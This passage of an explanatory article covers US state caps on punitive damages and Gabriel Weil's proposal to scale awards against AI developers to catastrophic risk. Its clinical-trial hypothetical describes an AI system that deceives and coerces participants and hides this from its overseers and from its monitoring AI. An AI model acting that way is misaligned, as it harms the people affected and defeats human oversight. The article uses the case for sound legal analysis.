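# State limits on punitive damages and legislation to authorize larger awards against AI developers

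## What are punitive damages, and why scale them to an AI catastrophe?

Punitive damages are money that a civil court orders a wrongdoer to pay, beyond the victim's loss, as punishment and to deter others. Some states call them exemplary damages. American courts have long awarded them against people and companies that acted maliciously or recklessly, and many state legislatures have set limits on them. Since 2024 Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has argued for using them in a new way, to charge AI developers for catastrophes their systems risked but did not cause. Such awards could be hundreds of times the victim's loss.

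### How a tort suit works

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as a careless car crash or a punch. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues the person or company she blames (the defendant), usually for money. The most common claim is negligence. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Weil listed what a plaintiff must prove: that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach in fact caused her injury, that the connection was close enough to justify liability (proximate cause), and that she suffered actual harm. For a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, courts instead apply strict liability, which means the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was.

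The judge decides questions of law, including whether punitive damages are available, and the jury decides questions of fact, including how much the defendant owes. A judge can overturn an amount that no reasonable jury could have reached.

Most of this law is state law, and most of it is common law, meaning that state judges made it case by case. State legislatures can override common law by passing statutes. This matters for Weil's proposal because a state's highest court can revise a rule that earlier judges made, but it cannot rewrite a valid statute just because it would prefer a different one.

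A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, money meant to make up for her loss. They cover medical bills, lost wages, and harms with no market price, such as pain. In theory, they leave her as well off as if she had never been injured.

To get punitive damages, a plaintiff has to prove something worse than carelessness. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, reserves them for outrageous conduct that springs from the defendant's "evil motive or his reckless indifference to the rights of others." *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes this passage. Recklessness means, roughly, knowing of a serious risk and going ahead regardless. In a 2024 AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil described it as doing something that even a normally unreasonable person would not have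 done.

Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove that against an AI developer, because a company may run every customary test and still release a system that nobody yet knows how to make safe. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School is more optimistic about existing law. He argues that a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended a release by saying it could not reduce the risk of egregiously dangerous behavior. If he is right, some AI cases would clear the threshold today. Developers seem unlikely to offer that defense, though, since each defendant in the suits over dangerous model behavior that Ramakrishnan examined answered that it had taken reasonable precautions.

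### Why compensation fails for the largest risks

Weil's argument begins with incentives. A company that releases a powerful AI system collects the profit, while strangers bear part of the risk. If the company expects to pay for whatever harm the system does, it has reason to treat that risk as its own, and perhaps to spend six more months on testing. Compensatory damages can give it that reason for ordinary accidents, but not for harm that exceeds what the company could pay.

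Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in one of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything it owns in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

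Insurance increases what a developer can pay, but Weil told AXRP that liability policies tend to top out around $10 billion. US regulators value a life at about $10 million in cost-benefit analysis, so a million deaths would count as $10 trillion in harm. A still larger catastrophe might leave no working courts, or no one alive to sue. Weil calls risks of harm on this scale uninsurable, though the threshold is unsettled. His original paper put it at $1 trillion, but in the interview he suggested starting lower and raising it for a developer that shows it can buy more coverage.

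Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using punitive damages to collect a developer's expected liability for a catastrophe before it happens, while a court can still enforce a judgment. These damages would apply in near misses, where an AI system causes limited harm in a way that shows a far larger harm could easily have happened. In these cases, the injured people can sue and the developer is still solvent. The jury would award compensation as usual, then add punitive damages based on the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by its cost. Weil argues that for this to work, the awards have to be available even where no human acted with malice or recklessness.

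### The clinical-trial example

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines a company that puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and from the less capable but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug badly harms the participants, and they sue.

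The system was misaligned, meaning it did not do what the people who deployed it wanted. This happened to become apparent over one drug trial. A system with longer-term goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage, and the people who deployed this one probably could not have been confident beforehand that it would fail in the milder way.

Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. If that amount is divided among the participants, each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation, so the punitive award is 200 times the loss.

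Real plaintiffs would not all suffer the same loss, and some injuries would have more to do with the larger danger than others. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, therefore gives a formula for the punitive damages S that each plaintiff receives:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm that a court could make the defendant compensate. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms. In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion and CP/CT is one hundredth.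 The participants' injuries are alike, so EP/EA is 1 and S is $20 million.

A developer that feared only near-miss lawsuits could train its systems to avoid small, visible failures without reducing the catastrophic risk. The formula's elasticity terms (EP and EA) help by directing the largest awards to plaintiffs whose injuries could have been prevented by the same measures that would prevent the catastrophe. But Weil conceded to AXRP that he still worries about developers eliminating the near misses without solving the underlying problem.

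Weil defines CT as expected compensable harm, but suggests that in practice a jury would estimate how much compensable harm the system has actually done. These numbers can be very different. Suppose that at deployment there was a one-in-ten chance of the system corrupting the drug trial, and no other compensable harm was in prospect. Expected compensable harm was then $1 million, and the formula gives each participant $200 million, or 2,000 times the loss. The developer would have faced a one-in-ten chance of a $20 billion bill, which matches the $2 billion risk it took. If the jury used the actual $10 million instead, the developer would have faced a one-in-ten chance of paying $2 billion, which is an expected $200 million, or a tenth of the risk it took. A ratio of 200 to one is therefore, if anything, low for Weil's purposes, because it charges the developer in full only if the near miss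 was certain to happen.

The same arithmetic limits how large a catastrophe punitive damages can deter. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, estimates that if 1,000 near misses occur for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they probably cannot deter the most extreme risks. If a developer could pay at most $10 billion, covering a $1 trillion catastrophe would take about 100 near misses for each one. Nobody knows whether AI systems will have many smaller failures for each catastrophe. Weil accepts that if near misses look unlikely, governments may need another safeguard, such as requiring approval before release, as they do for drugs.

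### Why Weil looks to legislatures

Weil thinks state courts could extend punitive damages to ordinary negligence and strict liability themselves, a step he calls "clearly within the common law powers of state courts." He also thinks it fits the best rationale for punitive damages, which is that compensation alone sometimes deters too little. If only one victim in 10,000 sues, a company that compensates that person pays almost nothing for the harm it did, whether or not anyone acted maliciously. The law-and-economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago for tying punitive damages to a wrongdoer's chance of escaping liability. Weil applies similar reasoning to a developer that would escape liability because the catastrophe left it bankrupt.

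Courts did not adopt Polinsky and Shavell's proposal, and Weil told AXRP that he does not expect them to adopt his. One reason is that many lawyers see punitive damages as an expression of public condemnation. On that view, it makes little sense to impose them on a company that was merely careless, let alone one that was not careless.

Courts would also have difficulty changing punitive damages law for AI alone. A court could decide that training advanced AI is an abnormally dangerous activity and apply strict liability only to that activity, since judges already apply the doctrine one activity at a time. But the malice or recklessness requirement for punitive damages is a general rule. Weil sees no way for a court to drop it for AI developers and keep it for carmakers and hospitals, whereas a legislature can write a statute that applies only to AI.

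Legislation also has an advantage in timing, because courts cannot announce their rules in advance. As Weil explained to Cognitive Revolution, courts decide cases as they come and give their reasons in written opinions, and only then does anyone have a better idea of what will happen in the next case. That works when technology changes slowly. But the expectation of having to pay shapes a developer's conduct, and if AI advances fast enough, developers may make their most important decisions before the first lawsuit ends. A legislature can set the rule before anyone is injured. It can also write a damages formula for juries to apply, or require developers to carry liability insurance, which a court has no power to do.

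Weil has continued to advocate this approach. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February 27, 2026 talk by him on strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

### Trout's objections

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), independent researcher Cristian Trout accepts Weil's account of the problem but not his solution. Trout calls the solution an unprecedented use of punitive damages that might violate the Due Process Clause, the constitutional bar on taking property without due process of law, and would require a major shift in doctrine across all of tort law. An AI-only statute would address the objection about the rest of tort law but not the constitutional one.

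Trout also doubts that harms correlated with uninsurable risks will be easy to find, which is close to the worry about rare near misses. Trout expects courts' estimates of the correlation to be improvised and erratic, and to leave out much of what experts know. Developers would then get an unclear signal about what to fix, and might find a strong legal team a safer investment than safety work.

Weil replies that estimation is a problem for anyone who wants to reduce AI risk, whether by regulation, subsidy or philanthropy, because they have to assume something about the size of the risk to judge which precautions are worth their cost. A regulator has to do this before anything has gone wrong, while a jury does it after a specific system has failed in a specific way, with expert witnesses from both sides. Weil told AXRP that rough, noisy awards would be good enough as long as juries do not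 lean systematically high or low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

This is a decent answer to someone who prefers regulation, but it is weaker against Trout's own plan. Under that plan, developers would pay the government an indemnity fee for each large training run, somewhat as nuclear operators did under the Price-Anderson Act. The fee would also be based on risk estimates, but these would come from a regular survey of many experts, including developers, whereas a jury produces one estimate for one case.

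Hindsight also helps the jury less than it first appears to, because N in Weil's formula is the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated at the time of deployment. Evaluators may use the failure to decide which routes to catastrophe to examine, but they are not supposed to raise their probabilities because of it. Random errors in awards this large also do not average out neatly, because a developer gets the full benefit of an award that is far too low but can go bankrupt before paying all of one that is far too high.

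Ramakrishnan also worries that punitive damages could discourage safety research inside AI companies. A developer that investigates the dangers of its own systems creates a record that it knew about them, and that knowledge can expose it to punitive damages. Larger awards would strengthen the incentive not to investigate. Weil's version weakens that incentive a little, because N also counts what the developer reasonably should have known.

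### Three layers of limits

A developer could challenge the $2 billion award on three legal grounds, including the common law and state statutes. The common law requires malice or recklessness, which would defeat the award in most AI cases unless a court or legislature had removed that requirement. Many states also cap punitive damages by statute, which might reduce the award even if the plaintiffs proved recklessness. A court willing to rethink the common law would still have to apply a valid cap.

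The federal Constitution limits the punitive damages that courts can award and legislatures can authorize. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards significantly above a single-digit ratio to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. It declined to set an absolute ceiling and left room for higher ratios where an especially outrageous act causes only a small economic loss. The clinical-trial award's ratio of 200 to one is more than twenty times the top of the single-digit range. Weil suggested to AXRP that a statute might also help justify higher ratios, because the Court is partly concerned with whether defendants had fair notice of what they could owe.

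## How do state statutes limit the size of punitive awards?

A cap takes effect after the verdict. The jury in Weil's clinical-trial example could still award $2 billion in punitive damages on top of $10 million in compensation, and in Florida, Ohio, Texas and Virginia nobody may tell the jurors that a limit exists. The judge would then cut the punitive award to the statutory maximum, which is $350,000 in Virginia. California has no cap, so the developer would need another ground for reducing the award.

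*Unfinished Business* (Tager, Nemetz and Longoria-Green, 2023), a paper for the US Chamber of Commerce, traces these limits to the tort reform campaigns of the 1980s and 1990s. Legislators were worried about large verdicts for familiar kinds of harm. According to an Indiana Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, the aims of Indiana's act included shrinking "the plaintiff's windfall recovery" and protecting defendants from excessive awards. The legislators were presumably not thinking of a defendant that did $10 million of harm while running a small risk of doing $1 trillion.

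### The forms a cap can take

The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Damages Caps in Product Liability Cases* (2024) gives the cap in every state for personal-injury suits over products, as of July 25, 2024. Georgia and Nevada exempt those suits but cap punitive damages in most others. With their caps added, the states divide like this:

| Form of limit | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No punitive damages, or only under a statute that authorizes them | Louisiana, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire, Washington | 6 |
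| Flat sum | Georgia, Virginia | 2 |
| Ratio to compensatory damages | Colorado, Connecticut, Ohio | 3 |
| Greater of a sum and a ratio | Alabama, Alaska, Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Missouri, Nevada, New Jersey, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, West Virginia, Wisconsin | 16 |
| Ceiling tied to the defendant's wealth or income | Kansas, Mississippi, Montana | 3 |
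| No general cap | Arizona, Arkansas, California, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Maryland, Minnesota, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, South Dakota, Utah, Vermont, Wyoming | 20 |

Twenty-four states cap punitive damages in at least one broad class of tort suits. This count is based on the statutes as written, so it includes Tennessee, whose cap a federal appeals court held unconstitutional in 2018. It could miss a state that caps awards only outside product cases.

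Nebraska and Michigan do not allow punitive damages. Michigan courts award "exemplary damages," but there the term means compensation for humiliation and outrage. In Louisiana, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Washington, courts can award punitive damages only where a statute authorizes them. This rule is less of an obstacle to Weil's proposal than it appears, because Weil expects to need a statute anyway.

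The Code of Virginia's *Limitation on recovery of punitive damages* sets a flat maximum of $350,000, unchanged since the legislature chose it in 1987. Georgia's limit for most torts is $250,000, according to Justia's *2021 Georgia Code* (2021).

Colorado caps exemplary, or punitive, damages at the amount of the injured party's actual damages (Counsel Stack, *Exemplary damages*, 2026). In *Vickery v. Evans* (2011), a defamation case, the Colorado Supreme Court slightly raised this limit by including prejudgment interest in the base figure. Connecticut caps punitive damages in product cases at twice compensatory damages.

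Ohio also allows punitive damages of up to twice compensatory damages, under the section of the Ohio Revised Code titled *Punitive or exemplary damages*. For a small employer, the limit is the lower of that amount and 10% of its net worth, up to $350,000. Outside manufacturing, a small employer has no more than 100 full-time permanent staff, so an AI company with few employees and a very high valuation could qualify. The definition of "employer" includes parents and affiliates, which probably stops a large developer from using a small subsidiary to get the lower limit. House Bill 447, in the 2025–2026 session of the Ohio General Assembly, would raise the state's dollar caps and index them to inflation. This would affect small employers but not a large developer, whose limit is a ratio.

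The most common cap is the greater of a fixed dollar amount and a multiple of compensatory damages. The fixed amount lets a plaintiff with a small loss collect a punitive award worth suing for, and the multiple sets the limit in larger cases. In New Jersey, for example, the limit is $350,000 or five times compensatory damages, whichever is greater. Nevada's cap is worded differently but works the same way. According to Justia's *2024 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2024), the limit is three times compensatory damages if those are at least $100,000, and $300,000 if they are less.

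Kansas, Mississippi and Montana tie their caps on punitive damages to the defendant's finances, but each also sets a maximum dollar amount, which would be the effective limit for a large AI developer. Kansas ordinarily limits awards to the defendant's highest annual gross income of the previous five years or $5 million, whichever is less. Montana limits them to 3% of net worth or $10 million, whichever is less, so the $10 million limit applies to any company worth more than about $333 million. The highest cap on Mississippi's scale is $20 million. Tager and colleagues object that such laws let juries take more from wealthier defendants, which is true only until a defendant is wealthy enough to reach the maximum.

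The remaining 20 states have no general cap, though their courts still review whether awards are too large. Utah's courts presume that a punitive award above three times compensatory damages is excessive, and Maine caps punitive awards only in wrongful death cases.

Tager and colleagues think the caps are too weak because they "often still permit very large awards." Ohio, for example, caps punitive damages at twice compensatory damages, so a company that causes $500 million of harm there can owe another $1 billion in punitive damages, for a total of three times the harm.

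When a near miss causes little harm, a cap set as a multiple of compensatory damages removes almost the whole punitive award. To support $2 billion in punitive damages, the clinical-trial participants would need $1 billion in compensatory damages in Ohio, and $400 million even in New Jersey or Missouri, where the five-to-one general ratios are the highest in the country.

### One cap or a hundred?

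In a lawsuit with 100 plaintiffs, the total punitive award depends heavily on whether the cap applies per plaintiff, per defendant, or to the whole lawsuit.

Virginia's $350,000 cap limits the total punitive damages against all defendants in an action. In *Donald B. Bavely v. Geneva Enters., Inc.*, the Fairfax County Circuit Court held that the cap applies once per lawsuit, even if the plaintiff brings several claims, but noted that no controlling authority had addressed the question. On this reading, 100 participants who filed separate lawsuits might each seek up to $350,000, or $35 million altogether.

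Florida's statute, as published by FindLaw (2025), limits an award to the greater of $500,000 and three times the compensatory damages of "each claimant." The multiplier clearly applies to each claimant separately, but the $500,000 could apply either to each claimant or only once. If 100 claimants each lost $100,000, the first reading would allow $50 million in total, because $500,000 is more than three times each loss. The second would allow $30 million, which is three times their combined losses.

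Under the more generous reading, Florida's cap would rise to $5 billion if the same $10 million of harm fell on 10,000 people who lost $1,000 each. That is well above the $2 billion that Weil's formula calls for, so the cap might not be an obstacle when an AI system does a little harm to a great many people. The federal constitutional limit would still be an obstacle, since each plaintiff would be asking for $200,000 on a $1,000 loss.

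The Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* limits exemplary (punitive) damages against a defendant to $200,000 or the sum of noneconomic damages (such as pain), up to $750,000, and twice the economic damages (financial losses), whichever is greater. Faegre Drinker's survey gives $750,000 as the maximum for the whole award, which does not match the statute.

The Supreme Court of Texas applied this rule in *K&K Inez Properties, LLC v. Kolle* (2026), a dispute over a flooded cattle property. Clay and Lacy Kolle owned 126 acres next to land where David Kucera, Valerie Kucera and their company were developing a subdivision. The Kuceras built a dam and berms, and the Kolles' land flooded. A jury found David and the company grossly negligent and assigned 40% of the responsibility to each of them and 20% to Valerie. The trial court awarded the Kolles $425,000 in economic damages and $900,000 in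 exemplary damages. An intermediate court cut the economic damages to $175,000 but left the exemplary damages unchanged.

The Kolles wanted each defendant's cap to be based on the full $175,000, which would have made each cap $350,000. The Supreme Court of Texas used only the share of the loss attributable to that defendant. David's share was 40% of $175,000, or $70,000. Twice that is $140,000, which is less than $200,000, so his cap was $200,000. The company's cap was also $200,000, and the most the Kolles could collect in exemplary damages fell from $900,000 to $400,000.

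The court reasoned that the statute ties exemplary damages to each defendant's own culpability. If the cap were based on the total loss, a defendant with a small share of the blame could face a much higher limit because of what others did. The court also refused to apply separate caps for Clay and Lacy, because the jury had made a single award of economic damages for property they owned together.

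The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) concludes that the ruling "meaningfully reduces" the risk to defendants in cases with more than one defendant. Many AI cases will have several, since one company may build a model, another may deploy it, and a user may misuse it. Suppose the clinical-trial jury put 40% of the responsibility on the AI developer and 60% on the drug company running the trial, and found only the developer grossly negligent. The developer's cap in Texas would be twice its $4 million share of the damages, or $8 million. If the developer bore all the responsibility, the cap would be $20 million.

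The court did not decide whether to combine separate economic awards for separate injuries, like those the trial participants would have. If the developer is the only defendant, 100 separate caps and one combined cap both come to $20 million, because twice $100,000 is $200,000. If the developer's share were 40%, a combined cap would be $8 million, but separate caps would still total $20 million. Each participant could collect $200,000, because that is more than twice $40,000.

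### Suing one at a time

Some states also limit repeated punishment for the same conduct. This could undermine Weil's proposal even where the cap is high, because the formula works only if the developer ends up paying every injured person's share.

In Ohio, a defendant can block punitive damages by showing that it has already paid punitive awards for the same conduct, in any state or federal court, that total more than the maximum in the current case. Suppose the trial participants sued one after another, with each limited to $200,000. The first two could collect, but their awards would total $400,000, which is above the $200,000 maximum, so the third participant would get no punitive damages. Ohio makes exceptions for newly discovered misconduct and for earlier awards that were "totally insufficient." Even then, the court must subtract the earlier awards from what it would otherwise allow,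 which would leave nothing here. On a literal reading, separate suits would produce $400,000 in punitive damages, while a joint suit could produce $20 million.

The bar applies more readily in Florida, where a single earlier punitive award for the same course of conduct is enough, unless a judge finds clear and convincing evidence that it was insufficient to punish the defendant. If the judge allows a later award, the court must subtract earlier awards from it. The same course of conduct includes the same design defect in similar units of a product, a description that seems to fit a flaw in a widely used AI model. A developer might welcome a modest punitive verdict in an early case in another state, because it could use that verdict to block punitive claims by later plaintiffs in Florida.

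### The clinical trial in seven states

Suppose all 100 participants sue one developer in a single action, their losses are purely economic, and no exception applies. Counsel Stack's *Maximum award of damages* (2026) gives Indiana's ceiling as the greater of $50,000 and three times the compensatory damages "awarded in the action." The Florida figure is based on the assumption that each claimant can receive up to $500,000.

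| State | Limit that applies | Maximum punitive award | Share of the $2 billion target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $350,000 for the action | $350,000 | 0.02% |
| Colorado | Equal to actual damages | $10 million | 0.5% |
| Ohio | Twice compensatory damages | $20 million | 1% |
| Texas | Twice economic damages | $20 million | 1% |
| Indiana | Three times compensatory damages | $30 million | 1.5% |
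| Florida | $500,000 per claimant | $50 million | 2.5% |
| California | No cap | $2 billion | 100% |

Under each of the six caps, the participants could collect less than a twentieth of the target. The $20 million allowed under Ohio's cap would cover the expected cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe only if its probability were no higher than 1 in 50,000, but the probability in Weil's example is 1 in 500.

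These percentages are also somewhat high, because the $2 billion target assumes the near miss is certain to happen. If its chance were one in ten, every capped state's share would fall to a tenth of the figure shown. Assuming purely economic loss also raises the Texas cap. People badly hurt by a drug would have pain and disability as well as medical bills. If half of each participant's loss were noneconomic, a combined Texas cap would be twice $5 million, plus $750,000, or $10.75 million.

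### Exceptions for profit

Several states raise the cap for defendants that put profit ahead of safety. Of the six capped states in the table, only Florida does so, raising the limit to the greater of $2 million and four times compensatory damages. The participants could receive $200 million, or 10% of the target, if the $2 million is available to each claimant, but $40 million if it is available only once.

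A plaintiff would struggle to use this exception against an AI developer. The developer's conduct must have been "motivated solely by unreasonable financial gain," and most developers could point to some scientific or medical purpose. The people who set company policy must also have actually known that the conduct was unreasonably dangerous and highly likely to injure someone. Knowing of a 0.2% chance of catastrophe would not be enough. The plaintiff would have to show that managers expected the smaller harm, but in Weil's example the system hid what it was doing from the managers.

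South Carolina's version is easier to satisfy. Profit need only be the primary motive, and a manager or director must have approved the conduct. The ratio rises from three to four, which would allow the participants $40 million. Faegre Drinker gives the alternative sum as $2 million, but the Chamber paper by Tager and colleagues gives it as $1 million.

Alaska, Kansas and Oklahoma go further by linking the ceiling to what the defendant gained:

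- Alaska normally allows $500,000 or three times compensatory damages. If financial gain motivated the conduct and the decision-maker knew the consequences, the limit becomes the greatest of $7 million, four times compensatory damages and four times the gain. A developer that gained $500 million could owe the full $2 billion.
- Kansas allows 1.5 times the gain if the misconduct was more profitable than the ordinary limit. Reaching $2 billion would take a gain of about $1.33 billion.
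- Oklahoma allows an award equal to the financial benefit, if that is more than $500,000 and more than twice actual damages, but only against a defendant that acted intentionally and with malice.

These rules could allow awards scaled to a catastrophe without a large compensatory verdict, at least against a developer that made a lot of money from the conduct. A court would have to decide what counts as the gain, which might be the profit from one drug trial or everything the developer earned by releasing its system six months early.

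The deeper problem is that a developer's gain can be much smaller than the harm it risks. If the developer made $10 million from deploying the system, Alaska's limit would be $40 million, four times the gain, however large the potential catastrophe. That penalty is enough to deter a company that expects to be caught every time. But if only one such deployment in ten leads to a near miss, the developer expects to pay punitive damages equal to 40% of its gain, and it may still come out ahead.

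### Exceptions for intent, products and class actions

Florida, Georgia and South Carolina remove the cap when the defendant specifically intended to harm the plaintiff. Ohio removes it only if the defendant has also been convicted of, or pleaded guilty to, a felony that required purposeful or knowing conduct. Texas lifts the cap for a list of felonies, most of which must have been committed knowingly or intentionally. The list includes fraudulent securing of document execution, which is roughly what an AI system does if it tricks people into signing consent forms.

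But no human in Weil's example knew about the deception, so these exceptions would not apply unless a court treated the system's deception as the company's own intent. They probably would not apply either in most cases where a developer accidentally loses control of a system, which are the cases Weil most wants to reach.

*C.R.S. Section 13-21-102*, as published by Public.Law, has an exception to Colorado's usual limit that lets a court raise exemplary damages to three times actual damages if the defendant willfully and wantonly continues the behavior while the case is pending. A developer that kept an unsafe system in service during the lawsuit might meet that test. In the clinical-trial case, the limit would rise from $10 million to $30 million.

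The product exceptions look more useful to plaintiffs because they do not depend on intent. Georgia's statute, as quoted in *McBride v. General Motors Corp.* (1990), sets no limit on the amount where the claim "arises from product liability." *Mack Trucks v. Conkle* explains that Georgia's $250,000 cap covers tort cases other than product claims and claims of specific intent. Nevada's cap does not protect the manufacturer, distributor or seller of a defective product. Plaintiffs in both states still have to prove conduct bad enough for punitive damages. If they can, whether the cap applies may depend on whether the court classifies the AI system as a product, which is not settled. In Georgia, that classification could determine whether the award is $250,000 or $2 billion.

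Classifying an AI system as a product does not help plaintiffs in every state. Connecticut caps punitive damages in product cases at twice compensatory damages, and Louisiana does not allow them in such cases.

Alabama and Montana exempt class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of a larger group, from their limits. According to Wilson Elser's *Punitive Damages Review* (2018), Alabama's usual limit for physical injury is $1.5 million, adjusted for inflation, or three times the plaintiff's compensatory damages, whichever is greater. That would allow the 100 participants at least $150 million in total if they sued individually, and an unlimited amount if they sued as a class. In Montana, suing as a class would remove the $10 million limit. People with different injuries from an experimental drug may have too little in common for a class action, but thousands of people who lost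 money in the same way because of an AI failure would be much better suited to one.

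## What must a plaintiff prove, and how is the trial run?

A cap on punitive damages matters only if the jury awards them. In many states, a plaintiff needs a judge's permission to ask for punitive damages, and at trial she must meet a higher standard of proof for them than for the rest of her case. In 2026, the highest courts of Florida and Massachusetts each refused to make punitive damages harder to obtain. Their rulings would help plaintiffs suing an AI developer, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that releasing a system with a small known chance of disaster was reckless.

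### Permission to make the claim

In an ordinary lawsuit, the plaintiff states what she wants at the start and gathers most of her evidence later. Since 1986, section 768.72 of Florida's statutes has required her to convince a judge that her evidence provides "a reasonable basis for recovery" before she can claim punitive damages or demand records of the defendant's wealth. The state's supreme court had warned in 1979 that plaintiffs could use demands for these records to force settlements where nothing justified punitive damages.

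Florida's appeals courts disagreed about how strong this early evidence had to be, and the question reached the state supreme court in a Palm Beach case. Isaac and Laura Perlmutter accused a neighbor of secretly collecting their DNA and using false test results to blame them for a hate-mail campaign. They wanted to seek punitive damages from the neighbor, from a lawyer who had allegedly helped collect the DNA, and from the insurance company that employed the lawyer. An appeals court refused to let them. It held that the judge must consider both sides' evidence and ask whether a reasonable jury could find the evidence for punitive damages clear and convincing, which is the standard at trial.

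Writing for a unanimous court in *Perlmutter v. Federal Insurance Company*, Chief Justice Muñiz (2026) rejected both requirements. The judge should decide from the claimant's evidence alone whether a reasonable person could conclude that the defendant committed intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Muñiz noted that legislators amended Florida's nursing-home statute in 2014 to require the tougher hearing that the appeals court had in mind, but did not make the same change to the general statute, section 768.72.

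*Florida Supreme Court rejects tougher test for pleading punitive damages* (Insurance Business, 2026) calls the judge's decision the "chokepoint" for access to a defendant's finances. Defense lawyers expect earlier demands for those records and more pressure to settle (Rabb, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court Ruling Could Mean New Pressure to Settle High-Dollar Lawsuits*). The effect may be modest, though, because Florida courts applying similar tests have often rejected punitive claims, as Muñiz pointed out.

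Minnesota and Illinois also keep punitive claims out of the first complaint. A Minnesota plaintiff must ask to add the claim later, with sworn statements that would support it if nobody contradicted them. The Illinois rule covers negligence and product liability suits over injury or property damage, and the plaintiff must show a reasonable likelihood of proving facts at trial that would support punitive damages. This seems more demanding than Florida's test, because an Illinois judge must predict to some extent how the trial will go.

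People suing an AI developer would find most of their evidence inside the company, in test results, release memos and messages between safety staff and executives. Florida judges must interpret the discovery rules generously when plaintiffs seek evidence of misconduct, so plaintiffs could request these documents before asking permission to claim punitive damages. They may not need permission if the developer moves the suit to federal court. In *Cohen v. Office Depot* (1999), the federal appeals court that covers Florida held that section 768.72's pleading rule conflicts with the federal rules and does not apply in federal court.

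### One trial or two

Evidence of a company's wealth helps jurors decide how large a penalty must be to affect the company. It can also turn them against the company before they have decided whether it did anything wrong. Some states therefore let the defendant insist on bifurcation, a trial in two phases. In a bifurcated Texas trial, the jury first decides liability, compensation and whether the conduct justifies exemplary damages. It then hears the evidence that bears only on the amount of those damages.

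Legal Newsline reports that Philip Morris asked for the same division in a Massachusetts suit over Barbara Fontaine's death from lung cancer at 60. She had smoked the company's cigarettes for more than 40 years. The trial judge refused. The jury awarded about $8 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages, and the judge cut the punitive damages to about $56 million, seven times the compensation.

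In *Fontaine v. Philip Morris USA Inc.*, Justice Wolohojian (2026), writing for the state's highest court, upheld the reduced award and let each trial judge decide whether to bifurcate the trial. Testimony from the company's chief financial officer filled only 20 of the 5,821 pages of trial transcript. The jurors deliberated for three days, found that a supermarket the family had also sued was not liable, and awarded less compensation than the family's lawyer suggested.

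In an AI catastrophe case, the developer would probably worry less about jurors hearing evidence of its revenue than about them hearing evidence of the catastrophe. Weil's formula does not use the defendant's wealth, but jurors might hear days of testimony about a trillion-dollar loss and then have to decide how much to award a clinical trial participant for pain. Bifurcation could keep that testimony out of the first phase, when jurors set compensatory damages, but only under a statute that dropped the recklessness requirement. As long as plaintiffs must prove recklessness, what the developer knew about the larger danger belongs in the first phase because it is evidence of the developer's state of mind.

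### Standards of proof

For most civil claims, the plaintiff wins if her account is more likely true than not. For punitive damages, most states require clear and convincing evidence, which Shearer (2003) describes in *Punitive Damage Awards, Caps, and Standards* as a high probability or reasonable certainty that the plaintiff is right. Shearer surveyed the states for Connecticut's legislature and found that a minority used the ordinary civil standard. Only Colorado required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, and it still does. Colorado also usually limits punitive damages to the amount of the plaintiff's actual damages.

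In Texas, ten of twelve jurors can normally decide a civil case, but the jury must also be unanimous in finding that the defendant owes exemplary damages and in setting the amount. One juror who doubts that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe could therefore block the award.

Philip Morris, supported by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), wanted the Massachusetts court to adopt the clear and convincing standard. Wolohojian applied the ordinary standard of proof instead, because the state's wrongful-death statute allows punitive damages for gross negligence or worse and does not mention a higher standard. The court had required stronger proof in cases about liberty, parental rights or free speech, but this case involved "merely a punitive financial penalty." Since Massachusetts allows punitive damages only where a statute authorizes them, this ruling would help the families of people killed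 in Weil's clinical trial more than it would help the survivors.

The higher standard usually applies to whether the defendant deserves punishment, not to how much it should pay. Under Florida's statute, *Punitive damages; burden of proof* (Florida Senate, 2025), a plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that she is entitled to punitive damages, but she must prove the amount only by the "greater weight of the evidence," the ordinary standard.

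### When is a small known risk reckless?

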